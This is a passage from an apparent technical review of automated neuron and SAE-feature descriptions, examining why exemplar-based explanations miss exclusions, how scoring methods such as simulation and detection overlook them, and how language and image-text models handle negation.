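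Most automatic descriptions follow a procedure that OpenAI introduced in 2023, which Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, it gave GPT-4 the 5 excerpts with the highest activations, formatted as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation. GPT-4 then wrote a simple description of the neuron's behaviour. Researchers later extended the approach to SAE features, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied a similar framework to millions of them.

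The choice of exemplars already removes the evidence for an exclusion, because all the dog unit's exemplars show dogs without snow.

Partial suppression leaves evidence only among the weaker activations. For the unit with an activation of 3 on dogs and 2 on dogs in snow, the top 95 exemplars again contain no snow. Ten pictures drawn at random from all 100 that activate the unit would include at least one dog in snow 42% of the time. Even then, the explainer might reasonably describe the unit as responding to dogs with or without snow.

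Friedman and colleagues argue that exemplars often lead to misleading descriptions when a unit follows an absence rule. The exemplars for their URL feature, for example, are web addresses, so the obvious description is "the end of a web address", which wrongly predicts that the feature fires on the twitter.com address. They make the same argument about counting rules, where a feature fires only if one pattern occurs often enough or more often than another. An exemplar that repeats the word "games" many times shows which word matters, but not how many repetitions make the feature fire. Friedman and colleagues don't count how many automatic descriptions are misleading in this way.

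The format of the prompt can hide evidence contained in the exemplars. Suppose a unit in a language model fires on "dog" unless "snow" appears earlier in the text, and one exemplar is "The dog ran home before the snow came, and the dog slept." The unit fires on the first "dog" but not on the second. OpenAI's format lists both tokens with their activations, so GPT-4 could detect that the second activation is zero. Lee and colleagues tested shorter formats. Their "Summary" format gives the plain text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens. "Dog" would be on that list, but the list would not show that the unit did not fire on the second "dog". Their "Highlight" format puts brackets around the strongly activating tokens, so only the first "dog" would be bracketed.

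"Summary" was the best format overall. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, it raised the average score, which measures how well another model can predict the activations from the description, from 0.17 to 0.21. It also shortened the prompt by more than half. With GPT-4, the formats scored about the same. If "Summary" makes the explainer miss a few exceptions, the average score would barely change.

The instructions also direct the explainer towards what is present. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the prompt for the first draft of a description includes the line "Focus on COMMON patterns across multiple exemplars". The dog exemplars all lack snow, but they also all lack almost everything else, so a summary of what they share will just mention dogs.

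Finally, the result is usually a single short description. Lee and colleagues print five descriptions of one neuron, each from a different prompt, but all five are variations on "words related to retail and stores". *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) criticises forcing one description on each neuron because it produces vague generalisations. But when a unit has an exclusion, leaving it out is a sensible way to save words. "Dogs" makes the right prediction for 995 of the 1,000 inputs, and correcting the other 5 would take three more words, "except in snow".

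### Descriptions that cover too much

Huang and colleagues tested 300 descriptions sampled from OpenAI's highest-rated 0.6%. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. If the neuron doesn't fire on one of these sentences, the description covers too much. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covers them. They checked the sentences by hand and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

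The average precision was 0.64, meaning that the neurons fired on 64% of the words and phrases that fit their descriptions. The average recall was 0.50, so the descriptions covered only half of the text that activated the neurons. A missing exclusion lowers only the precision. In the small example, "dogs" has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1.

Missing exclusions could account for many of the errors that lower precision to 0.64, but other kinds of error contribute too. One neuron, described as "days of the week", fires on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Another neuron, supposedly for reflexive pronouns, fires on "themselves" but not on "herself". The first neuron may fire on every day except Thursday, or it may respond only to Wednesday, in which case its description should be narrower rather than include an exception. The two sentences also differ in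 other ways, so the day may not be the reason. Testing all seven days in the same sentence would help to settle this.

Huang and colleagues use an imaginary neuron to explain how the descriptions could get these results despite their high ratings. The neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's rating used 5 texts with top activations and 5 random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the 5 random texts does is about 0.5%, so the error will almost never affect the rating.

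Later descriptions can be too broad as well. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, tested descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website of automatic descriptions of SAE features. They had a language model write texts to match each description and measured whether the texts activated the feature. One feature's description was about web development and programming instructions, but a matching text about HTML produced an activation of zero. The feature responds to the programming language Dart, and a text about Dart's libraries produced an activation of 136. GPT-5 had described another feature as responding to third-person verbs ending in "-s", but that feature fires on the word "Hates" in film titles.

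Both descriptions need a narrower concept. "Dart" is enough to describe the first feature, whereas a description that starts from "programming" would have to exclude HTML, Python, Java and every other language. An exception is useful when no short positive phrase exists, as with dogs that aren't in snow.

Errors in the main concept also seem to be a much bigger problem than missing exclusions. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, only 21% of the texts written from Neuronpedia's default descriptions activated the feature strongly enough to count as a success, compared with 39% for descriptions by GPT-5. By contrast, if a unit activates on texts about dogs unless they mention snow, and 5% of those texts do, the description "dogs" would still succeed 95% of the time.

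### Showing the explainer silent inputs

One remedy is to show the explainer inputs on which the unit is silent as well as inputs on which it fires. How well this works depends on the choice of silent inputs. The dog unit is silent on 905 inputs, and only 5 of these show dogs in snow. A random sample of 5 silent inputs has a 2.7% chance of including one of them. The other 900 show no dogs, so a sample drawn only from those would further support the description "dogs".

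Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their evaluation. They tested their rules on each feature's top exemplars and an equal number of random texts that didn't activate it. They write that this test favours recall over precision because random sampling rarely finds inputs that resemble the exemplars but don't activate the feature.

An input of that kind is a *hard negative*. In the small example, the hard negatives are the 5 pictures that show a dog but don't activate the unit, and all 5 contain snow. An explainer given 5 pictures of dogs without snow and these 5 of dogs in snow has a good chance of finding the exclusion. It could still mistake the cause if all the snow pictures also showed dusk, as in the earlier example.

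Without labels, one could look for inputs that are similar to the exemplars but leave the unit silent. One could also reuse the first test by Huang and colleagues, which produces new phrases that fit the description, and show the explainer those on which the unit is silent. The explainer may invent exceptions, because a few silent texts may have something in common by chance. Logical formulas have the same weakness, as the condition about "hair" in the sentence model showed.

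A language model can also write one description for a neuron's positive activations and another for its negative ones. For the dog unit's values before ReLU, the two descriptions would be "dogs" and "snow". Together they work like the weighted sum "dog − snow". A reader could guess that snow offsets dogs, although neither description contains an exception. The dogs in snow have a value of 0, so they would appear in neither set of exemplars.

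Like the search for the lowest activations, this only works if negative values mean "inactive". Otherwise the two descriptions would describe two separate functions. SAE features usually have no negative activations, so one would have to use their values before ReLU.

### Writing new inputs to test a description

OpenAI proposed another remedy alongside its original method. GPT-4 generates possible counterexamples to a description, then revises the description based on how strongly the neuron activates on them. OpenAI found that this improves the scores.

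A counterexample to "dogs" could be a wolf that activates the unit, which would call for a broader description, or a dog that doesn't, which could reveal an exclusion. To find the exclusion, GPT-4 would have to come up with a dog in snow, although snow appears in neither the description nor the exemplars. Some suppressors are easier to guess, such as twitter.com for a feature that responds to web addresses. Similar classes are also natural candidates, and Hesse and colleagues found several among their suppressors.

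Two more recent systems turn this step into a series of experiments. Han and colleagues give GPT-5 a feature's 10 strongest exemplars, and it proposes four possible descriptions. For each description, it writes a text that should activate the feature, measures the activation, and accepts, rejects or refines the description. It can also keep the description and write another text to find out why the first text failed.

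*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents FeatureExplainer, which tests each description on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not. It compares competing descriptions on seven measures, then revises them to correct their weaknesses.

A missing exclusion shows up only when a text that should activate the unit fails to do so. The description "dogs" predicts that the unit will fire on a dog in snow, so a text about a dog in snow belongs with the 12 that should activate the unit. The 12 texts that should not activate it might be about cats or wolves, and if the unit did not fire on these, that would support the description.

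The table shows how likely various samples are to include a dog in snow if 5% of new inputs with dogs also contain snow, as in the small example.

| Inputs | Chance of at least one dog in snow |
|---|---|
| 5 top exemplars | 0% |
| 5 random silent inputs | 2.7% |
| 1 new input with a dog | 5% |
| 3 new inputs with dogs | 14% |
| 12 new inputs with dogs | 46% |
| 20 new inputs with dogs | 64% |
| 5 silent inputs chosen because they show dogs | 100% |

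The system by Han and colleagues would therefore accept "dogs" 95% of the time after a single test. A later prompt requires at least two or three tests per description, but even three give only about a 14% chance of finding the exclusion. FeatureExplainer does better with 12 tests, if it varies the setting of the dogs enough. If one of the 12 texts fails to activate the unit, FeatureExplainer must then identify snow as the cause. The clearest way to check is to remove the snow from the same text and test it again.

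Prompts can encourage such tests. Han and colleagues ask for one hypothesis about "what might NOT activate this feature" and for at least one negative control. Their example answers for further tests include "She left for Paris", "I bought it for $5" and "Batteries last for hours", which all keep the word "for" but change its use. These sentences are much more informative than unrelated ones because they can show that the feature responds to only some uses of the word.

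Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined description ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. This is weaker evidence than it appears. Each original competed against up to four refined descriptions, so if all five were equally good, one of the refined ones would come first 80% of the time. The result for Gemini is almost exactly what chance would produce, and GPT-4o mini did worse than that. (When the process stopped early, there were fewer refined descriptions and the figure for chance would be lower.)

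Individual examples are more convincing. One feature's original description was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, and the refined descriptions correctly added that the text is in informal French. As with Dart, the improvement comes from a more specific positive concept, and none of the descriptions printed in the paper contains an exception. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute most of the improvement to adding missing constraints and narrowing descriptions that were too broad. An exclusion is also a constraint, so the method could produce one if its tests happened to reveal it. The process costs about $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini, which is 34 times as much as a single description but still cheap enough to add more tests.

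Liu and colleagues use several agents to split a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings, between two and six per neuron on average, and refine a description for each. The result resembles a formula of concepts joined by OR. Refinement raised the average correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. But all the meanings come from text that strongly activates the neuron, so the system starts with the same lack of evidence about exclusions as OpenAI's procedure.

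### Training an explainer on activations

He and colleagues generate descriptions without exemplars. They take the feature's direction from the sparse autoencoder's decoder and insert it into the explainer's own activations, and the explainer then describes it in words. This removes the bias in the choice of exemplars, but the decoder direction may not contain the exclusion either.

An explainer that receives only a feature's decoder direction can't detect an exclusion that appears only in the encoder weights. The "starts with S" feature from the section on absorption had encoder weights s − h, so the word "short" switched it off, but its decoder direction was still s. A feature that fires on every word starting with S, including "short", could have the same decoder direction, so the explainer couldn't tell the two features apart.

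The training data are another obstacle. The explainer first learns to imitate descriptions from Neuronpedia, which mostly come from exemplars. It then writes several candidate descriptions for each new feature, and another model writes texts to match each candidate. The score of a candidate e is the highest activation that any of its texts produces:

s(e) = max aₜ,

where aₜ is the feature's activation on text t. Further training teaches the explainer to prefer high-scoring candidates to lower-scoring ones.

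This score rewards an explainer for finding what activates the feature, but not for stating exceptions. Suppose the explainer proposes "dogs" and "dogs, except in snow" for the dog unit. The texts for "dogs" would almost always include at least one without snow, so both descriptions would score 1. Since the training needs a difference in scores, it can't teach the explainer to prefer the more accurate description.

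If the score used the average activation instead of the highest, exceptions would affect it, but only slightly. "Dogs" would score 0.95 and "dogs, except in snow" would score 1. A narrower description such as "dogs on a beach" would also score 1. To reward the correct exception, the score would have to include texts about dogs in snow, to check that the unit doesn't activate on them, and other texts about dogs, to check that the description isn't too narrow.

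He and colleagues did improve the positive part of the descriptions. In the layer where 21% of the texts from Neuronpedia's default descriptions succeeded, their explainer's descriptions reached 46%. If the main concept in a feature's original description was inaccurate, correcting it matters far more than adding a missing exception.

### Descriptions that contain an exception

Some automatic descriptions state what a feature doesn't respond to. Han and colleagues print their system's descriptions of 11 features, and three of them name specific things that don't activate the feature. For comparison, they print Neuronpedia's descriptions of four of these features, and none includes an exception.

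One feature of the language model Qwen3-4B responds to the word "amnesty". Its description limits the feature to the lowercase word and adds "not 'Amnesty International' or derived forms". This exception removes nothing, like an empty NOT in a logical formula, because the organisation's name is capitalised and therefore already excluded.

The exception could also mislead a reader about the cause. Qwen3-4B processes text from left to right, so its activations on "Amnesty" can't depend on a word that comes later. If the feature doesn't activate on "Amnesty" in the organisation's name, "International" can't be the reason. The capital letter is a more likely cause, in which case the feature also wouldn't activate on "Amnesty" at the start of an ordinary sentence.

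Another description concerns code that prevents two parts of a program from using the same data at once, often with a command called "lock". It includes a warning that ordinary uses of "lock", "unlock" and "Sherlock" leave the feature at its baseline, which the system had tested with the sentence "He turned the lock on the door." The warning is useful because someone who saw only the word "lock" in the exemplars might expect the feature to fire on door locks. But it only clarifies the positive part of the description, which already leaves out door locks because they aren't code. Similarly, "dogs, not wolves" only clarifies what "dogs" means, whereas "dogs, except in snow" excludes some dogs.

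The third example is less clear. It describes certain grammatical patterns in definitions and adds that the feature is inactive on some related ways of joining words. The exception would be a real exclusion if these overlap with the patterns in the positive part, which they might. Even so, a few printed examples can't show how common such descriptions are, because Han and colleagues may have chosen them for their detail.

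It is also unclear whether the exceptions make the descriptions more accurate. Han and colleagues tested 10 features per layer in four layers of each of three language models. Their descriptions predicted activations better than Neuronpedia's in 11 of the 12 layers and equally well in the other, and were better in all 12 at producing text that activates the feature. But these results are averages over whole descriptions, and most of the improvement could come from more precise positive concepts. To measure the effect of an exception, one could score the same description with and without it on inputs where the two versions make different predictions, though there may be no such inputs for "not 'Amnesty International'".

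Artificial units with known behaviour would make it easier to measure how often explainers miss exclusions. OpenAI's "neuron puzzles" are invented activation patterns, each with a correct description. Lee and colleagues used 19 of them to compare prompts, measuring how similar in meaning the explainer's description was to the correct one. The average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.87 for every prompt. This measure is poorly suited to detecting missed exclusions, because "dogs" and "dogs, except in snow" are very similar descriptions.

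The FIND benchmark offers a more direct test because some of its functions have exceptions on part of their domain. But an average score over all the functions would not show how often language models detect these exceptions. Measuring that would require a separate score for the inputs where the exceptions apply, just as the 5 dogs in snow need to be scored separately from the other 995 inputs.

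## How well language models and image-text models understand negation

Automated pipelines usually have a model read each description, so the model has to understand negation, such as the "except" in "URLs, except those with twitter". How well models do this depends on the model and the task. Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial model from 2026, ignored the negation in about 40% of cases in one test and answered every question correctly in another.

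### From BERT to current models

The first widely used language models already had this problem. According to *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026), Ettinger showed in 2020 that BERT mostly ignores negation when it fills in a missing word. In the same year, Kassner and Schütze argued that training on plain text doesn't teach models enough about negation. Truong and colleagues tested GPT-3 and related models in 2023. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), they found that larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less, unless the models had been trained to follow instructions.

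Newer models still often fail when a question adds "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of questions from six existing benchmarks, some of which supply a text or an image. Each pair contains an ordinary question, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and a version that adds "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Each model answered the two questions separately. The last column covers only cases where the model answered the ordinary question correctly.

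| Model | Ordinary question correct | Answer changed under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 63% |

The models therefore repeated the original answer in 37 to 71% of cases. When they changed it, the new answer was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

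On negated questions, the open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, although the strength of this effect varied. Models also tend to favour a particular answer to negated questions. When that was also the original answer, they repeated it more often in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark.

These questions are odd, which makes the results harder to interpret. Almost any city is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model might assume that the "not" is a mistake. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to remove 17% of the pairs they constructed, mostly because the negation changed more of the meaning than intended. In describing the evaluation, they also don't say whether the two commercial models could reason before answering.

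### What happens inside the model

Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of the negation inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, in cases where the model had found a suitable alternative. By the middle layers, the negation shifted the activations at the last token of the prompt in a similar direction for all questions. When they subtracted the average shift at the most effective layer, Gemma returned to its original answer in up to 49% of cases. The subtraction had a much weaker effect in Llama and Qwen.

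In Gemma, the shift causes some attention heads to give less weight to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". It causes others to give more weight to "the capital of", which supports cities in general. It also causes certain neurons to promote particular cities, such as Paris, and these tend to be the same cities regardless of the original answer.

Gemma suppresses the original answer and promotes a favoured alternative, apparently without using "Madrid" to work out what to exclude. This fails if the suppression is too weak or the favoured alternative is the original answer. One attention head reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% when Gemma succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Doubling the changes in 256 selected neurons stopped Gemma from repeating the original answer in 41% of the failed cases.

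Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, explain the failures differently. They used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and checked whether a model preferred a correct next word to an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. Six open models scored 92 to 97% without the negation but 45 to 58% with it. Yet in at least 95% of the pairs, adding the negation moved the model's preference in the right direction.

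They attribute the errors to attention in later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated concept. For example, a model may complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird" because "bird" and "fly" often appear together. With the best layer chosen for each model, blocking this attention raised accuracy to 64–69%.

Zhou and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B handles negation mostly by building a representation of the opposite concept, though it also suppresses the negated one. For "not a gas", for example, the middle layers promote "solid". Words related to the opposite were among the most promoted in over 80% of examples, while words related to the negated concept were among the most suppressed in just over 30%.

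The choice of questions may explain part of the difference between the two papers. "Not a gas" leaves only a few options, so a model can treat it as a positive concept, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city. Descriptions of units can contain either kind of negation. "Not indoors" is close to "outdoors", but "not in snow" has no obvious counterpart, and a model that read it as "on grass" would be wrong about dogs on a beach.

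Larger models also seem to represent negation in general, beyond the word "not". *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* (Tariq, Cong and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested Gemma-2-27B on sentences with invented words, so that knowledge of the world couldn't help. The study found a small set of SAE features that fire on "no", "never", "fail" and "un-". Changing these features reversed the model's logical state. The much smaller GPT-2 Small had no such abstraction and scored close to chance on the tasks.

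Those features fire on negation but don't exclude anything, like the feature for "stop" after "don't". Other features take part in processing a negation even though their own meaning is positive. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, Zhou and colleagues found a feature that promotes "Windows" and ".exe". A description of it would probably mention only Windows. Zhou and colleagues inspected about 50 features for each of 20 examples and found interpretable ones for only 8.

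### Training language models to respect a "not"

Yoon and colleagues based a training method on their diagnosis. It takes the change that the negation already causes in the model's scores for possible answers and enlarges it:

target = s + β · (s_neg − s),

where s contains the scores for the ordinary question and s_neg those for the negated one. Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 without the negation, and 8 and 7 with it. The negation has moved both scores in the right direction, but Madrid still wins. With β = 2, the targets are 6 for Madrid and 8 for Paris. The method chooses the smallest β that gives an alternative a sufficient lead, and it requires a larger lead when the model was more confident in its original answer.

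They trained Gemma 3 12B on questions from one benchmark. After training, it changed its answer in 97% of cases on new questions from that benchmark, up from 58%, and in 85% of cases on the other five benchmarks, up from 47%. Its general ability hardly changed.

Standard training methods changed the answers about as often as the new method or more often, but had worse side effects. Training on example answers made the model give the same answer to 92% of the negated questions of a given type in the benchmark it was trained on. Two methods that penalise the original answer often produced answers of the wrong type. In a separate comparison of cases where the favourite answer was also the original one, the new method raised the rate of changed answers only from 34% to 40%.

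Another approach is to train a model to predict whether the next sentence will contain a negation. Tan and Blanco assembled 1.8 million examples for this, with 214 different negating expressions. They measured the effect on CondaQA, a reading test described in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025). Crowdworkers took 1,289 Wikipedia passages that contain a negation and rewrote each in three ways: paraphrasing the negated sentence, changing which part of it the negation applies to, and removing the negation. A model that overlooks the negation will give the same answer for versions that need different ones.

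BERT's accuracy on this test rose from 46.8% to 50.1% after training on words like "unable" and "careless". Training on multiword expressions, such as "rather than" and "with the exception of", raised overall accuracy to 48.9%, but accuracy on questions involving such expressions fell slightly, from 44.6% to 43.9%. Descriptions of units are likely to use these multiword expressions. But BERT is a small, old model, and the other models that Tan and Blanco trained have at most 3 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence of how well current large models understand negation.

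### Image-text models

CLIP and SigLIP compare a list of numbers for the picture with one for the text, so a negation can only affect the result if it changes the text's list in the right way, and it usually doesn't.

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested how well image-text models understand negation with a benchmark called NegBench. In one task, the model chooses the right caption for a picture from four options. Captions say that the picture includes A, does not include B, or includes A but not B. The last form is that of an exclusion. Most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best result was 39%, for CLIP on one set of photographs. SigLIP did no better than CLIP, and neither did larger versions of CLIP.

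The average combines very different results for different types of caption. On another set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption was affirmative but only 3% of the time when it was negated. If a picture shows a dog and no cat, for example, the correct caption is "This image does not include a cat", and a wrong one is "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" will score the wrong caption higher because that caption mentions something in the picture, which explains how CLIP can do much worse than chance.

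SigLIP would probably treat "a dog without snow" the same way, and could match the phrase more closely with the 5 pictures of dogs in snow than with the other 95.

A likely cause is that captions rarely mention what is missing from a picture. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, cite an estimate that at most 0.7% of the captions used in training contain a negation. Training also rewards a model for matching pictures with the right captions, which the model can usually do by recognising the words for objects.

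CLIP processes negation to some extent. In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) tested CLIP on pictures with two captions each, and it chose the right caption in 69% of cases. They also traced the effect of the word "no" through CLIP's text encoder. In the early layers the effect stays at the word itself, and from the fourth layer on it moves to the end of the sentence. A few attention heads respond specifically to "no", but they respond the same way whether CLIP chooses the right caption or the wrong one.

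Additional training helps, but the size of the gain depends on the data. Alhamoud and colleagues generated about 70 million captions, many with negations, for 10 million pictures. Training on these captions raised accuracy on the four-way choice from 39% to 54% for CLIP, and from 29% to 56% for NegCLIP, a version of CLIP designed to handle sentence structure better.

ConCLIP, an earlier attempt, was trained on negated captions that all followed one template. It separates negated captions from affirmative ones, but gives "no dog" and "no cat" almost the same representation. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, it scored 99.7% on captions like its training data but only 25.7% on a four-way multiple-choice test from another source.

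Xiao and colleagues leave CLIP unchanged and add a correction to its score:

S = S_CLIP − λ · max(S_neg, 0).

S_CLIP is the ordinary score for the whole caption. S_neg measures how well the picture matches the negated concept, such as snow in "a dog without snow", and λ determines how much of S_neg to subtract. Small extra networks identify the negated concept and set λ. Subtracting S_neg is much like giving a concept a negative weight in a linear explanation, except that the weight for the same concept can vary between pictures. The corrected model scored 96.6% on ConCLIP's own kind of caption and 34.5% on the four-way choice. The second score is better than ConCLIP's but below the 39% that Alhamoud and colleagues measured for plain CLIP on a similar test, although the two setups may differ.

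Language models that accept images are a different kind of model from CLIP and do not necessarily share its weakness. In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 74% and 69% of cases on the two benchmarks with images, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 61% and 57%. Both models changed their answers more often on these two benchmarks than on any of the text benchmarks.

### Tests closer to reading a description

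To apply the description "URLs, except those with twitter" to a text, a model only has to check whether the text contains a URL and whether it contains "twitter", and then combine the two results. Strong language models do very well on tasks of this kind. Answering "What is not the capital of Spain?" is different because the model has to reject an answer it has just recalled and find another.

Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, gave models sets of rules such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true" and asked whether a given proposition follows. They used logic programs to confirm the right answers. Some rule sets contain loops, for example when b is true if c is not, and c is true if b is not. Logicians have several ways of reading "not" in a loop, so the prompt specifies one. Descriptions of units normally contain no loops, so the rule sets without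 loops are the better comparison.

| Model | Correct, rules without loops | Correct, rules with loops | Answer changed with the order of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 81% | 35–52% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78% | 30–51% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 65% | 62–72% | 54% |

The ranges cover three types of loop. The last column comes from a second test, in which Bao and colleagues listed the same rules in four different orders.

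Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer in about 40% of cases in the test by Yoon and colleagues. Here it made no errors in the main test, although a typical rule set contains a much longer chain of reasoning than a description with one exception. Its failures with "What is not the capital of Spain?" therefore don't suggest that it would misread "dogs, except in snow".

The three open models made errors even without loops. DeepSeek-R1 made errors although it reasons before it answers, so reasoning alone does not prevent them. However, some of its errors with loops arose because it reached the right conclusion and then reported it badly.

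Models also make few errors when applying rules with exceptions written in ordinary language. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), models had to apply professional rules with documented exceptions. In 3.5% of the relevant responses they followed the general rule although an exception applied, and in 1.3% they used an exception that did not apply. For a unit described as "dogs, except in snow", the first error would be predicting that it fires on a dog in snow, and the second would be predicting that it does not fire on a dog in the rain.

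Avoiding words that an instruction forbids is a related skill. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play the Italian version of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using five related words. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b obeyed the rules in 97% of cases when it could reason first and in 72% when it couldn't. Reasoning first probably lets a model notice a forbidden word before using it. Gemma 3 4B obeyed the rules in 91% of cases without a separate reasoning stage.

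Newer models are also better at obeying a harder rule, not to use a particular letter. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) separates real violations from refusals and from cases where the model used the letter only to restate the rule. It counted 156 real violations for Claude 4.6 Opus and 72 for Claude 4.7 Opus. For OpenAI's models, the number fell from 50 for GPT-5.2 to 8 for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.2 also refused 443 times, which partly explains its low number of violations.

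None of these tests has a model predict a unit's activation from a description that contains an exception, but they suggest that a strong language model will rarely misread such a description if it is clearly worded. Even a capable reader can't be sure what an ambiguous description such as "fires on dogs, not snow" means.

Smaller models handle negation less reliably, which matters because a pipeline may use a cheap model to read thousands of descriptions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites an audit of ethical decisions by Elkins and Chun (2026), in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation. In the benchmark's own tests, accuracy also depended greatly on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as the word "not".

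The most effective way Bao and colleagues found to help the open models without training them was to have them translate the rules into a logic program and let a solver work out the answer. On 44 rule sets, this raised accuracy from 59% to 95% for Qwen, from 62% to 89% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 49% to 74% for Llama. Asking the models to state the value of each proposition before answering helped less. Training two other small models on correct solutions raised their scores to over 90%, but one of them did no better than before training when the same problems were worded differently.

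A pipeline could split the task this way, with a small model judging dogs and snow separately and a line of code combining the answers with AND NOT. Linear explanations similarly keep negation outside the text, as a minus sign on a concept's weight.

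## Whether scoring methods notice a missing or misread exclusion

A description that omits an exclusion loses points only if the test includes inputs that the exclusion covers. For the dog unit, those are the 5 pictures of dogs in snow, and many tests would include none of them. Misreading an exclusion can do more harm, because the correct description may then score lower than the incomplete one.

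### Predicting the activation on every token

OpenAI scored its descriptions by *simulation*. A model called the *simulator* reads the description and predicts the unit's activation on every token of some new texts. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p over all tokens together:

r = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² · Σ (p − p̄)² ),

where a bar marks an average. To apply "dogs, except in snow", the simulator has to find the words for dogs, check whether the text mentions snow, and predict zero if it does.

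OpenAI's test used 5 texts with top activations and 5 random ones. Suppose each input in the small example is a short text with a single activation. Five random inputs then have a 2.5% chance of including a dog in snow. If they include none, "dogs" gets a perfect score of 1. If they include one and no other dogs, the score falls to 0.82. Scored on all 1,000 inputs, "dogs" would get 0.97.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested more generally which scores can detect a description that is too broad. In their *Extra Labels Test*, they take a unit's correct concept, add the label to random inputs until about twice as many have it, and check whether the score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation fell by that much for 99.9% of real units on an unbiased sample, but for only 60% when half of the sample had top activations and half was random. Omitting the exception for snow is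 a much smaller error than doubling the label, because it increases the number of inputs covered only from 95 to 100.

Predictions can get a fairly high simulation score without using the description. OpenAI's published data list each neuron's top five texts before the random ones. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts and nowhere else. It averaged 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, which favours it. Even so, much of the score evidently depends on telling the top texts from the random ones, and an exclusion in the description rarely helps with that.

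### Judging whole texts and marked words

Predicting every token takes a lot of compute, so many newer pipelines ask the simulator for yes-or-no answers. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced two such tests, detection and fuzzing, and released them in the software package delphi.

In *detection*, the simulator judges whether a whole text activates the unit. A common score is balanced accuracy:

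BA = ½ · (share of activating texts accepted + share of silent texts rejected).

For the dog unit, a simulator given the description "dogs" accepts all the activating inputs and 5 of the 905 silent ones. If the test draws its silent inputs at random, the expected score is ½ · (1 + 900/905), or 99.7%. If the silent inputs all contain dogs, the score is ½ · (1 + 0), or 50%, the same as guessing. In general the score is 1 − h/2, where h is the share of the test's silent inputs that show a dog in snow.

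A test with 100 random silent inputs, as in the paper that introduced detection, has a 56% chance of containing no dog in snow, in which case "dogs" would score 100%. Real descriptions score far lower, which makes a loss of 0.3 percentage points even harder to notice. For example, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, used detection and fuzzing on SAE features that respond to a single language and found an average accuracy of 74%.

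They also report an average precision of 85%, but precision depends on the choice of silent inputs too. The explanation "dogs" has a precision of 95% on the full dataset. In a balanced test, this would rise to 99.5% with random silent inputs and fall to 50% if the silent inputs were all dogs in snow.

Balanced accuracy also discourages explainers from stating uncertain exceptions. If the unit does not fire on dogs in snow, adding "except in snow" raises the score by 0.28 points. If the unit fires on all 100 dogs, adding it makes the simulator reject 5 of the 100 activating inputs, which lowers the score by 2.5 points. An explainer that maximises its expected score should therefore state the exception only if it has at least a 90% chance of being correct. With IoU, omitting a true exception and adding a false one each lower the score by 0.05, so a 50% chance is enough.

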